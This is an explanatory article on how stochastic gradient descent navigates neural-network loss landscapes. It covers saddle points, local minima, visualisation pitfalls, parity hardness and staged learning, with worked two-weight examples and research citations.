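# How stochastic gradient descent moves a neural network's weights across the loss landscape

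## What is being minimised, and how does SGD move the weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic procedure for choosing them. It starts from random weights. It then measures the network's error on a few examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. Researchers often describe this procedure geometrically. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, the error is the height of a surface above that point, and training is a walk over that surface, which is called the loss landscape.

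According to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the network's architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule determine the path the weights take. An experimenter can inspect all four and record every weight and gradient at every step. The subject is hard, in their account, because these simple parts interact in a system with a huge number of dimensions.

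### The loss

A typical layer of a network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, x). The output feeds the next layer. The entries of every layer's W and b, joined into one list, form the weight vector w, which is a single point in weight space.

For a training example i, a loss function turns the distance between the network's output and the correct output into a number ℓᵢ(w). With numerical outputs this is often the squared error. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the piece of text that actually came next. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

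L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w)

Developers want to minimise the population loss, which is the average loss over every example the data source could produce. They cannot compute it because they do not know the data's distribution. Instead, they minimise the training loss and estimate the population loss on held-out examples, as Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal explain in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016).

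### The update

The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and points in the direction of steepest increase. Ordinary gradient descent steps the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η scales. Each such step requires a pass over all n examples. SGD saves most of that work by drawing a random subset of B examples, the mini-batch, and using only their average gradient:

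w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t), where g(t) = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w(t)), with the sum running over the mini-batch.

(Adam and its relatives, the usual choice for language models, rescale this step separately for each weight.)

The mini-batch gradient g equals the full gradient on average. If every example is equally likely at each draw, the expected gradient of one draw is (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), which is the full gradient, and averaging B draws does not change that expectation. A larger batch reduces the variance. If single-example gradients have variance σ² around the full gradient, the sum of B independent draws has variance Bσ², and dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B², which leaves σ²/B. The typical error therefore falls only as 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In practice, programmers usually shuffle the data and work through it without repeats. These draws are not quite independent,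 so the variance of a single batch is also multiplied by (n − B)/(n − 1), which is close to 1 for small batches and zero when the batch is the whole data set.

SGD's noise is worth accepting because full gradient descent repeats work when training examples are similar. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Full gradient descent then does ten times the necessary computation at every step, while SGD does exactly what it would have done on the small set. Real data contain few exact copies but many near-copies. The noise does little harm early on, when nearly every example would move the weights in the same direction. It does more harm near the end, when different examples would move them in different directions and a given step may well lead away from the minimum. Larger batches reduce the noise, but in the simplest theory the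 extra computation per step roughly cancels that gain. Their practical advantage comes from hardware, since a graphics processor handles many examples at once.

The method behind SGD is older than the networks it now trains. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) considered an experimenter who can set a level x and observe a noisy response, whose average M(x) is an unknown function that only rises or only falls. The experimenter wants to find the level at which M(x) equals a given constant. Robbins and Monro gave a rule for choosing each new level so that the sequence converges to the answer. If M is the slope of a loss and the constant is zero, this rule is SGD with a single weight. Textbooks still give conditions on the step size that go back to their paper. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the weight can move any distance, and their squares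 must add up to a finite number, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. A learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the step number, satisfies both conditions.

Gradient descent in a network with many layers requires the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, including those in the inner layers. Backpropagation computes these slopes by applying the chain rule backwards from the output layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used it to adjust the weights of such networks repeatedly to reduce the gap between actual and desired output. The units between the input and output layers came to represent useful features of the task, which earlier, simpler learning procedures could not achieve.

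Robbins and Monro assumed a slope that only ever rises, which means a loss with a single valley, but the loss of a deep network has no such simple shape. For losses of general shape, Bottou and colleagues prove weaker results. With a fixed learning rate, the average squared length of the gradient along the path falls to a floor proportional to the learning rate and to the gradient noise. With learning rates that shrink as Robbins and Monro required, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero in expectation. These theorems, which also assume that the slope changes at a limited rate, guarantee that SGD reaches nearly level ground, but not that the loss there is low.

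### Level ground

A critical point is a weight vector at which the gradient is zero. It is a global minimum if no weight vector has a lower loss, and a local minimum if none nearby does. It is a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as at the top of a mountain pass.

Telling these apart requires second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. Near a critical point, a small move v changes the loss by approximately ½ vᵀHv, so the Hessian describes how the surface curves in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the matching eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. If all eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point. If an eigenvalue is zero, second derivatives show no curvature in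 that direction, and classifying the point may require higher derivatives. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. A minimum with high sharpness curves strongly in at least one direction, though it may be nearly flat in every other.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example that has all these features is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinear function. It multiplies its input by b and then by a. Train it on a single example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is

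L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Researchers still study this toy problem. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, analyses how gradient descent behaves on exactly this loss. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, covers a wider family of losses that replace the square with some other function of the product ab.

The slopes are (ab − 1)b for the weight a and (ab − 1)a for the weight b. Both are zero only when ab = 1 or when a and b are both zero. On the curve ab = 1 the loss is zero, so every point of the curve is a global minimum. The curve has two branches, one with both weights positive and a mirror image with both negative. At the origin the loss is ½ and the Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues +1 and −1. The origin is a saddle point, because moving away from it along a = b lowers the loss and moving away along a = −b raises it. The landscape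 has no local minimum worse than the global ones.

On the curve of minima, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalue along the curve is 0, because the loss does not change in that direction. The other eigenvalue is a² + b², which is the sharpness. Since ab = 1, the sharpness equals (a − b)² + 2, so its minimum is 2, where the two weights are equal.

| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind of point |
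|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ½ | −1 and 1 | saddle point |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 2 | global minimum, lowest sharpness |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 0 and 4.25 | global minimum |
| (4, ¼) | 0 | 0 and 16.06 | global minimum |

Sharpness has no upper limit along the curve, as Gan points out. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) connects sharpness to balance in the larger problem of splitting a matrix into two factors. The sharp minima are those where one factor is much bigger than the other. All the minima in the table compute the same function, output equals input, so sharpness here is a property of the weights and cannot be determined from what the network does.

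At (0.5, 0.1), the product ab is 0.05, so ab − 1 = −0.95 and the gradient is (−0.095, −0.475). With η = 0.1, one step subtracts a tenth of the gradient, which moves the weights to (0.5095, 0.1475) and lowers the loss from 0.451 to 0.428. The smaller weight moves five times as far as the larger one because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight.

Because of that exchange between the two weights, a² − b² stays constant in the limit of infinitely small steps. A finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which here takes it from 0.24 to about 0.238. With very small steps, the starting point therefore determines which minimum the weights reach. From (0.5, 0.1), they reach roughly (1.06, 0.94), where the sharpness is 2.01. Larger learning rates can lead elsewhere.

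So far the steps have involved no randomness, because there is only one training example to sample. If the network instead has two examples, both with input 1 but with correct outputs 0.5 and 1.5, the average loss becomes ½(ab − 1)² + ⅛, which is the same landscape raised by an eighth. With a batch size of one, the step from (0.5, 0.1) now lands on either (0.5045, 0.1225) or (0.5145, 0.1725), depending on which example is drawn. The midpoint of the two is (0.5095, 0.1475), where the noiseless step landed.

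At the minimum (1, 1), the two single-example gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). They average to zero, but each step still moves the weights, so with a fixed learning rate SGD keeps jittering around the curve. But if a network is flexible enough to fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at that fit, and the noise disappears there.

### Three senses of "sub-optimal"

People who ask whether SGD finds sub-optimal solutions may have quite different failures in mind.

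The first is high training loss. SGD has stalled, or was stopped early, at a loss well above the lowest the network could reach. This is a failure of optimisation in the narrow sense, and developers can see it directly.

A solution may also have low training loss but high loss on new data. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a predictor that stores every training example with its correct answer and responds arbitrarily to everything else. It has zero training error but has learned nothing useful. They split the population loss of a trained model into the lowest value that the chosen family of functions allows, the excess from having only n examples, and the change from stopping short of the training minimum. The last term can be negative, because stopping training early often gives a model that does better on new data despite its higher training loss.

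The third sense is undesired behaviour at low loss. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect a disease in X-ray images, and every image of a sick patient in its archive has a small marker in one corner. A network that responds to the marker has low loss on the training images and on further images from the same archive, but it fails on images from another hospital. The loss may also measure the wrong thing, such as how much people like an answer when the developers wanted true answers. A model can then be at the lowest point of the landscape and still behave badly. None of the three terms in the split above captures this, because all three are defined using the given loss. A good model and a bad one may be two points at the same height on the landscape. The two-weight network is too simple to show such a case, since it computes the same function at all its minima.

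### What pictures of landscapes leave out

A plot of L(a,b) over the plane shows the whole two-weight landscape, but a real network has too many weights to plot this way. The familiar images of mountain ranges and smooth bowls show a two-dimensional slice through a space with up to billions of dimensions. To make one, a researcher takes a trained weight vector w*, picks two directions u and v, usually at random, and plots L(w* + αu + βv) for a range of α and β. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) made some of the best-known images this way in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, and also explained what can go wrong.

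A slice through the loss landscape can hide a saddle point, even with only two weights. Along the line a = −b through the origin, the loss is ½(s² + 1)², so the plot shows a valley whose lowest point is the saddle. The problem gets much worse with many weights, because the curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. If a critical point in 1,000 dimensions has 990 eigenvalues of +1 and ten of −1, the expected curvature along a random direction is 0.98. Practically every random slice then looks like a minimum, although the loss falls along ten independent directions. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) reports that random slices generally misrepresent saddle points. In one constructed example in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), only about 0.5% of 10,000 random projections revealed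 the saddle. Both works recommend slicing along eigenvectors of the Hessian.

If a slice shows a hump or a pass, the full landscape has one too, but a slice that shows neither is only weak evidence that the landscape has none. Li and colleagues therefore computed the most negative and most positive Hessian eigenvalues across their plots. For one network whose plot looked like a smooth bowl, the negative values stayed below 1% of the positive ones in magnitude over a large region. This is decent evidence that the plot missed no major feature there, though the loss can still fall along a direction of slight negative curvature.

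The scale of the weights can also distort the plot. In a network that uses max(0, x), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function the same. But a step of fixed length is then small relative to one layer's weights and large relative to the other's, so the plotted valley changes shape. Li and colleagues saw this effect in an image classifier trained once with batches of 128 and once with batches of 8,192. Along the straight line between the two solutions, the small-batch one looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they turned on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide. Most of the difference came from the size of the weights. They correct for this distortion by scaling each random direction to match the size of the weights it perturbs.

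Pictures of SGD's path need even more care. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.00003. Projecting a training run onto a random plane therefore removes almost all of its movement. Li and colleagues got informative plots only by choosing the plane after training to fit the path as closely as possible. Those planes captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in their runs, and the rest was in directions outside the plane.

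## Do networks get stuck in bad local minima?

Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it may be unable to leave a valley whose floor lies well above the lowest point of the landscape. Researchers call such a floor a bad, or spurious, local minimum. In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues called this risk the most obvious drawback of backpropagation. They also reported that their networks very rarely got stuck, except when a network had only just enough connections for its task. In their view, extra connections add dimensions to weight space, and these provide paths around the barriers.

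In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), however, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that the squared error of a single neuron with an S-shaped response can have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with the dimension. Practical experience has mostly supported the view of Rumelhart and colleagues, and theory now partly explains why.

### Linear networks have none

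Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, every local minimum of the squared error is global. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended this to any number of layers of any width, and showed that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle.

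A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix Z. The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of Z, and all the landscape's complications come from splitting Z into layers. At a critical point above the global minimum, the network either has unused capacity or has learned a weaker pattern in the data in place of a stronger one. In both cases, some small change to the layers lowers the loss. The origin of the two-weight network is an example of unused capacity.

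Earlier proofs needed extra assumptions about the data, such as a target matrix of full rank. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) requires only that no input feature in the training data is a linear combination of the others. In the paper's numerical experiments, gradient descent quickly reached the set of solutions that no linear transformation of the inputs would improve, and bypassed the saddles on its way to the global minimum.

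These theorems prove that stacking layers does not by itself create bad minima. But they are about deep linear networks, which can compute only what a single matrix can, so they don't show what happens in networks with nonlinear functions.

### Counting signs

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) argued that saddles rather than minima are the usual obstacle in nonlinear networks too. A popular calculation makes this plausible. A minimum in N dimensions cannot have negative curvature in any direction. If the signs of the N curvatures were independent coin flips, all of them would be positive with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a million for 20 weights and about 10⁻³⁰¹ for 1,000.

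The signs of the eigenvalues are not independent, however. Even for a large random symmetric N×N matrix with no other structure, the probability that all eigenvalues are positive falls roughly as 3^(−N²/4), as Dean and Majumdar showed in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2006). This is far smaller than the 2^(−N) that independent coin flips would give.

The Hessian's eigenvalues are also not equally likely to be positive or negative. For squared error, the Hessian is the sum of two matrices. One comes from products of first derivatives and never has a negative eigenvalue. The other is weighted by the errors the network still makes, so it shrinks as the fit improves. Critical points with low loss are therefore much more likely to be minima than those with high loss. This supports the argument of Dauphin and colleagues, since the worrying minima are the ones with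 high loss. In small networks trained on images, they found that critical points with higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues.

A more serious gap in the counting argument is that there can be many minima even if they are a tiny fraction of the critical points. If a landscape had 3ᴺ critical points and a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of them were minima, it would still have 1.5ᴺ minima. SGD also doesn't pick critical points at random. The argument is a decent reason to expect saddles, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular network.

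### Some bad minima are real

A bad local minimum is easy to build by hand. Suppose a network's hidden units compute max(0, x), and their biases are so low that every unit outputs zero on every training example. Small changes to the hidden weights then have no effect, and the network outputs a constant. If no other constant fits the data better, the weight vector is a local minimum, even if the fit is poor. This construction needs a response function with an exactly flat part and a starting point where every unit outputs zero on every example. Ordinary random initialisation of a wide layer almost never produces such a starting point.

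Safran and Shamir's *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) gives a less contrived example. One network, the teacher, generates the correct outputs, and a student network of the same form is trained to reproduce them. The teacher is a sum of k units of the form max(0, w·x), with weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. Safran and Shamir proved, with computer assistance, that when the student also has k units, bad local minima exist for k between 6 and 20. In experiments, training often ended in these minima, and more often as k grew. The construction depends on the student being no larger than the teacher, and slightly larger students failed far less often, much as Rumelhart and colleagues had observed.

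Spare units do not eliminate all bad minima. In *Spurious Local Minima Exist for Almost All Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved that deep networks with plenty of spare weights still have them, for almost any nonlinear response function and almost any set of inputs. They proved only that these minima exist, not that training from a random start ever reaches one.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) raised a different problem in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They first trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, then switched to the correct labels and continued with plain SGD. The networks fit the correct labels, so they were not stuck at a high training loss, but they did much worse on new images than networks trained normally. This requires a deliberately harmful starting point and no explicit regularisation, meaning measures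 that discourage complicated solutions. When the researchers used weight decay and altered copies of the training images, the bad start did no lasting harm.

### Strict and degenerate saddles

A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The origin of the two-weight network is a strict saddle, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. Near it, each step of gradient descent multiplies the component of the weights along a = b by about 1 + η, and the component along a = −b by about 1 − η. If the weights start exactly on the line a = −b, they converge to the saddle. But any displacement off that line grows exponentially. With η = 0.1, a displacement of one millionth reaches 0.1 after about 120 steps.

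A little noise is therefore enough to escape saddle points. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) added a small random displacement to each SGD step, so that the noise had a component in every direction. They proved that if every saddle is strict, meaning that it curves downward in some direction by at least a fixed amount, this procedure gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of weights. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) used full gradient descent and added noise only where the gradient was nearly zero. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the number of weights only as a power of its logarithm. Both theorems assume that slopes and curvatures change at a limited rate, and neither guarantees that the local minimum is a good one unless the loss has no bad minima.

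The guarantee no longer holds if the example has a third weight. The loss becomes ½(abc − 1)², and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin. Along a = b = c = t, the loss is approximately ½ − t³ near the origin, so it falls as t increases from zero even though the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalue. Kawaguchi had already pointed out that linear networks with three or more layers of weights have degenerate saddles like this one.

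Gradient descent can take a very long time to leave a nearly flat region. Suppose all weights start at 0.001 and η = 0.1. With two weights, gradient descent needs about 50 steps to bring them to 0.1. With three it needs about 10,000, and with four about five million. If t is the weights' shared value, the slope for each weight is roughly t with two weights, t² with three and t³ with four. A small random kick helps little, because the loss is still almost flat where the weights land.

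No general method handles all degenerate saddles. A point can pass every test based on second and third derivatives and still have a way down that only fourth derivatives reveal. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, proved that finding a point that also passes the fourth-derivative test can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in all cases.

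Changing the training procedure can sometimes change the loss surface. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) studied predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation that lets the neurons' activity settle before updating the weights. He found that in fully connected networks, this method in effect descends a rescaled loss that is easier to navigate under certain conditions.

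### Hard to learn without bad minima

Some functions are easy for a network to represent but practically impossible for it to learn by gradient descent. The standard example is parity, in which the network must determine whether an unknown subset of its n input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Flipping any bit in the subset flips the answer, so knowing only part of the subset doesn't help predict the answer.

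When a network is trained to compute the parity of an unknown subset of n input bits, the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is correct. With the answer coded as +1 or −1 and squared error as the loss, the target affects the slope for a weight only through its average product with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. There are 2ⁿ possible parities, and over uniformly random inputs they are all uncorrelated with one another. The derivative's squared correlations with all of them therefore add up to its mean square, and each parity accounts for 2⁻ⁿ of that total on average. With 50 bits, the target's typical contribution to a slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the derivative's root-mean-square size.

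Kearns generalized this kind of reasoning in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), proving that no method that relies only on averages of limited precision can learn the whole class of parities in polynomial time. Full-batch gradient descent is such a method, and the result also applies to mini-batch SGD within limits on batch size and gradient precision.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can fail on such targets without falling into bad minima. The paper studies tree tensor networks, which are trees of small tables of adjustable numbers. Each node combines the vectors from its children and passes the result to its parent. The combination is linear in each vector separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If the tree is a simple chain, it is a linear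 network.

Branching allows a tree tensor network to do logic. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, then a 2 × 2 × 2 table of zeros and ones can act as any gate with two inputs, such as AND. The network can therefore compute every logical formula in which each variable appears once, including parity. Tree tensor networks are thus hard to train in the worst case for the same reason as ordinary networks.

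The main theorem is that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum with zero loss. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all weight vectors that compute the same function. Of the minima (1, 1) and (2, ½) in the two-weight network, only the first is a minimum-norm point. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, it stays at such points, for the same reason that a² − b² stays constant in the two-weight network. Weight decay drives the weights towards these points exponentially fast, but it adds a term to the loss, and the theorem covers only the loss without that term.

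The proof also shows that a critical point can be hard to leave even when it is not a local minimum. At a minimum-norm critical point above the global minimum, some connected group of N nodes uses only part of the dimensions available on the links between them. If only some of those nodes move into the unused dimensions, the output stays the same, because a neighbour that has not moved multiplies the change by zero. If all N move together by an amount t, the output changes in proportion to tᴺ. One can always choose the direction of that change so that it reduces the error, which means the point is not a local minimum. But the way down gets flatter as the group gets larger.

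Besides minimum norm, the theorem assumes squared error, a network without loops, and a target that the network can represent exactly. It concerns the population loss, so finite training data are a further complication. Furman and colleagues collect counterexamples for the four main conditions:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Minimum norm | A tree with three leaves has a bad local minimum with squared norm 14, although other weights with squared norm 8 compute the same function |
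| Exactly representable target | Fitting a table with three or more indices by a single product of vectors generally has bad local minima |
| Squared error | Two-layer linear networks with a narrow hidden layer can have bad critical points |
| No loops | Ring-shaped networks can have bad local minima even with many spare dimensions |

If only the minimum-norm condition fails, a weaker result still holds. From every point with loss above the global minimum, some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. But the path may first cross a long flat region, where the gradient is zero and so gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

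For the parity of all n bits, with n a power of two and at least 4, Furman and colleagues arrange n − 1 nodes in a balanced tree and set every number in every table to ½, so the network gives both possible answers a score of ½ whatever the input. This setting is a critical point, and within a distance r of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. The exponent arises because all n/2 leaves and the root must move before the output gains any correlation with the target's parity pattern. In the paper's terms, the saddle has order at least n/2. At a distance of 0.1, the bound is a constant times 10⁻⁹ for 16 bits and a constant times 10⁻³³ for 64 bits, though the constant may differ between the two cases. They suspect that the true order is n − 2, which they have checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

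The theorem about minima is very secure because the researchers verified it with the proof assistant Lean. Their explanation of hardness is more tentative. They prove that an extremely flat saddle exists and present flat saddles as a possible cause of slow learning, but they don't prove that training gets held up there. Tree tensor networks are also quite different from the networks in everyday use. Still, the result shows that a landscape can be free of bad minima and yet impractical to descend. The section "Why does training progress in stages?" covers the order in which training passes saddles on more ordinary tasks.

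### Channels that look like minima

A training run that has almost stopped may be on a plateau rather than at a minimum or a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari showed in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (2000) how critical points of small networks produce critical points in larger ones. Suppose a network is at a critical point, and one hidden neuron with output weight a is replaced by two copies with the same input weights and output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The network computes the same function for every γ, so the larger network has a line of critical points. Most are usually saddles, but a stretch of the line can consist of local minima.

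Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, 2025) trained small networks without bias terms on a two-dimensional regression task. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended on such a stretch, where two neurons together compute what one neuron could. Adding bias terms eliminated almost all of these traps.

They also found long channels running alongside the lines. In each channel, the input weights of two neurons become more and more alike, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The two large outputs nearly cancel, leaving the difference between two almost identical neurons divided by a tiny distance ε, as in a numerical estimate of a derivative. In the limit, the pair computes an ordinary neuron plus the product of a linear function of the input and the derivative of the neuron's response. Engineers deliberately build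 units of this second kind, called gated linear units, into some networks.

The loss keeps falling along the channel, but the slope shrinks as ε³ while the curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η cannot follow a valley once the sharpness reaches 2/η, a limit explained in "How does the learning rate decide which minima can be reached?" It therefore stalls near the channel's entrance, at ordinary-looking weights where the slope is almost zero, which resembles a flat local minimum.

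Martinelli and colleagues found that training from standard random weights reached channels with substantial probability on every data set they tried, and more often when the target function was rough. A stall in a channel need not mean a poor solution, since final training losses there were similar to those at ordinary minima. In one example with four weights, the best solution lies at the infinite end of a channel. The evidence comes from small networks with smooth response functions. The researchers expect channels in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

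### A different optimiser goes deeper

Even if SGD does not usually get stuck at high loss, it may still stop well above the lowest loss available. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that chooses each direction using curvature estimated from recent changes in the gradient. Their version of L-BFGS set the step length by searching along that direction and used all the training data at every step, while SGD used batches of 64.

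The researchers trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits. Three were classifiers, and the fourth was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. For each network and method, they ran 75 random starts and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached considerably lower training loss on all four networks. When they instead took each run's weights at the point of lowest test loss, the two methods performed about equally well on test images.

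They also measured how isolated the solutions were. For 300 random pairs in each set, they bent the straight line between the two solutions into a curve of low loss and recorded the highest loss along it. For the three classifiers, this maximum was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions. The autoencoder was the exception, perhaps because L-BFGS hardly overfitted there. Further L-BFGS training raised the maximum in only two of the four networks.

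SGD therefore ended these runs with a higher training loss than was achievable, which is a mild form of sub-optimality in the first sense. Part of the extra depth may come from scale. Once a classifier gets every training image right, it can lower its loss further by making all its outputs larger, and the L-BFGS weights were more spread out. The two methods also differ in sampling noise, use of curvature and choice of step length, so Yu and Morozov's comparison cannot isolate the effect of noise. The section "Do flat minima generalise better?" covers whether deeper minima are worse on new data.

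## Why does training progress in stages?

The training loss of a neural network often stays almost level for a long time, drops quickly, and then levels off again at a lower value. Saddle points explain many of these plateaus. If the initial weights are small, training starts near the saddle at the origin and leaves it as the network learns one part of the task. Training then slows near another saddle until the network learns the next part. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

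### One component at a time

The two-weight network shows where the delay comes from. Let the correct output be s instead of 1, so the loss is ½(ab − s)². In the limit of infinitely small steps, a changes at the rate (s − ab)b and b at the rate (s − ab)a. The product u = ab therefore changes at the rate (s − u)(a² + b²). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

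Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow again at the end because s − u is small. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Setting u(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the target:

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With a starting value u₀ of 0.001, this takes about 1.33 time units for a target of strength 3 and about 3.45 for a target of strength 1.

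A larger linear network learns many such targets at once. It computes a matrix, which is a sum of components that each turn one input pattern into one output pattern. A component's strength is its singular value, and the number of components with non-zero strength is the matrix's rank. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2014). If the input features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the target's components, each component follows the equation above independently of the others. The network therefore learns the strongest component first.

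Suppose the target has two components, with strengths 3 and 1. The loss starts near 5. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one has reached only about 0.014. The loss then levels off a little below 0.5, near a saddle where the stronger component is fully learned and the weights for the weaker one are still close to zero. Smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. With u₀ at one millionth, the time between the two half-way points grows from 2.1 to 4.4.

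Waiting times are much more sensitive to the starting point in deeper networks. For three layers of weights, the general formula in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). For a component of strength 1, lowering u₀ from one thousandth to one millionth doubles the wait in a two-layer network but multiplies it by about eleven in a three-layer network.

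Corlouer and colleagues mainly studied how mini-batch noise affects this process. They modelled SGD as a smooth descent plus random noise whose size depends on the current weights. In a two-layer network with error-free training labels, the variance of the noise along a component is proportional to u²(s − u)², so it peaks when the component is half learned (u = s/2).

In simulations, SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. The derivation assumes that the weights are perfectly balanced and aligned, but the order held even when they were not. The smooth model's timing was less accurate. In one comparison, it took 30 time units to learn all components, while actual SGD took 200.

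### Beyond linear networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the account to several other kinds of network. It started from Fukumizu and Amari's finding that critical points of a small network reappear in larger ones. A large network can also keep behaving like a small one during training. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so together they act as one unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero.

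A stage of training then goes as follows. The network leaves a saddle where it behaves as if it had h units, moves along a path where it behaves as if it had h + 1, and slows down near the best solution available with h + 1 units. This gives a definition of simplicity for each architecture. A solution is simple if it has low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a network that uses max(0, x), few filters in a convolutional image network, or few attention heads in a transformer. (Transformers are the networks behind language models, and attention heads are the parts that let each position in a text use information from other positions.)

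Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why the units don't all develop at the same time. In linear networks the cause is the data, because stronger components grow faster in every unit. In a simplified form of attention, the cause is chance differences between the initial weights. Each attention head grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current size, so a small initial advantage becomes a large lead. If two units follow dv/dt = v² from 0.001 and 0.0009, the second has reached only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

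Their simulations confirmed several predictions of this account. Extra heads shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the largest initial values were then closer together, while extra units made little difference in the linear network. When all components had equal strength, the linear network had only the first plateau, while the attention model still had later ones.

The general results about critical points and paths are theorems, but the claim that training follows these paths rests on heuristic arguments for two-layer networks and on simulations for deeper ones. A two-layer network with the S-shaped response tanh starts out like a linear network, but its weights then don't stay on a path where it behaves like a narrower network, so it probably has no such stages in general. There are also no stages if a single unit is enough to fit the data.

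Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that, in deep networks that use max(0, x), the matrices in the deeper layers are close to rank one along the fastest path in the first escape from the origin. Their lower bound on the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its second largest grows as the fourth root of the layer's position, so it only doubles for a layer sixteen times deeper. Early layers can have higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues constructed a data set where the first layer has rank two. They conjecture that a sequence of further saddles follows, but have not proved it.

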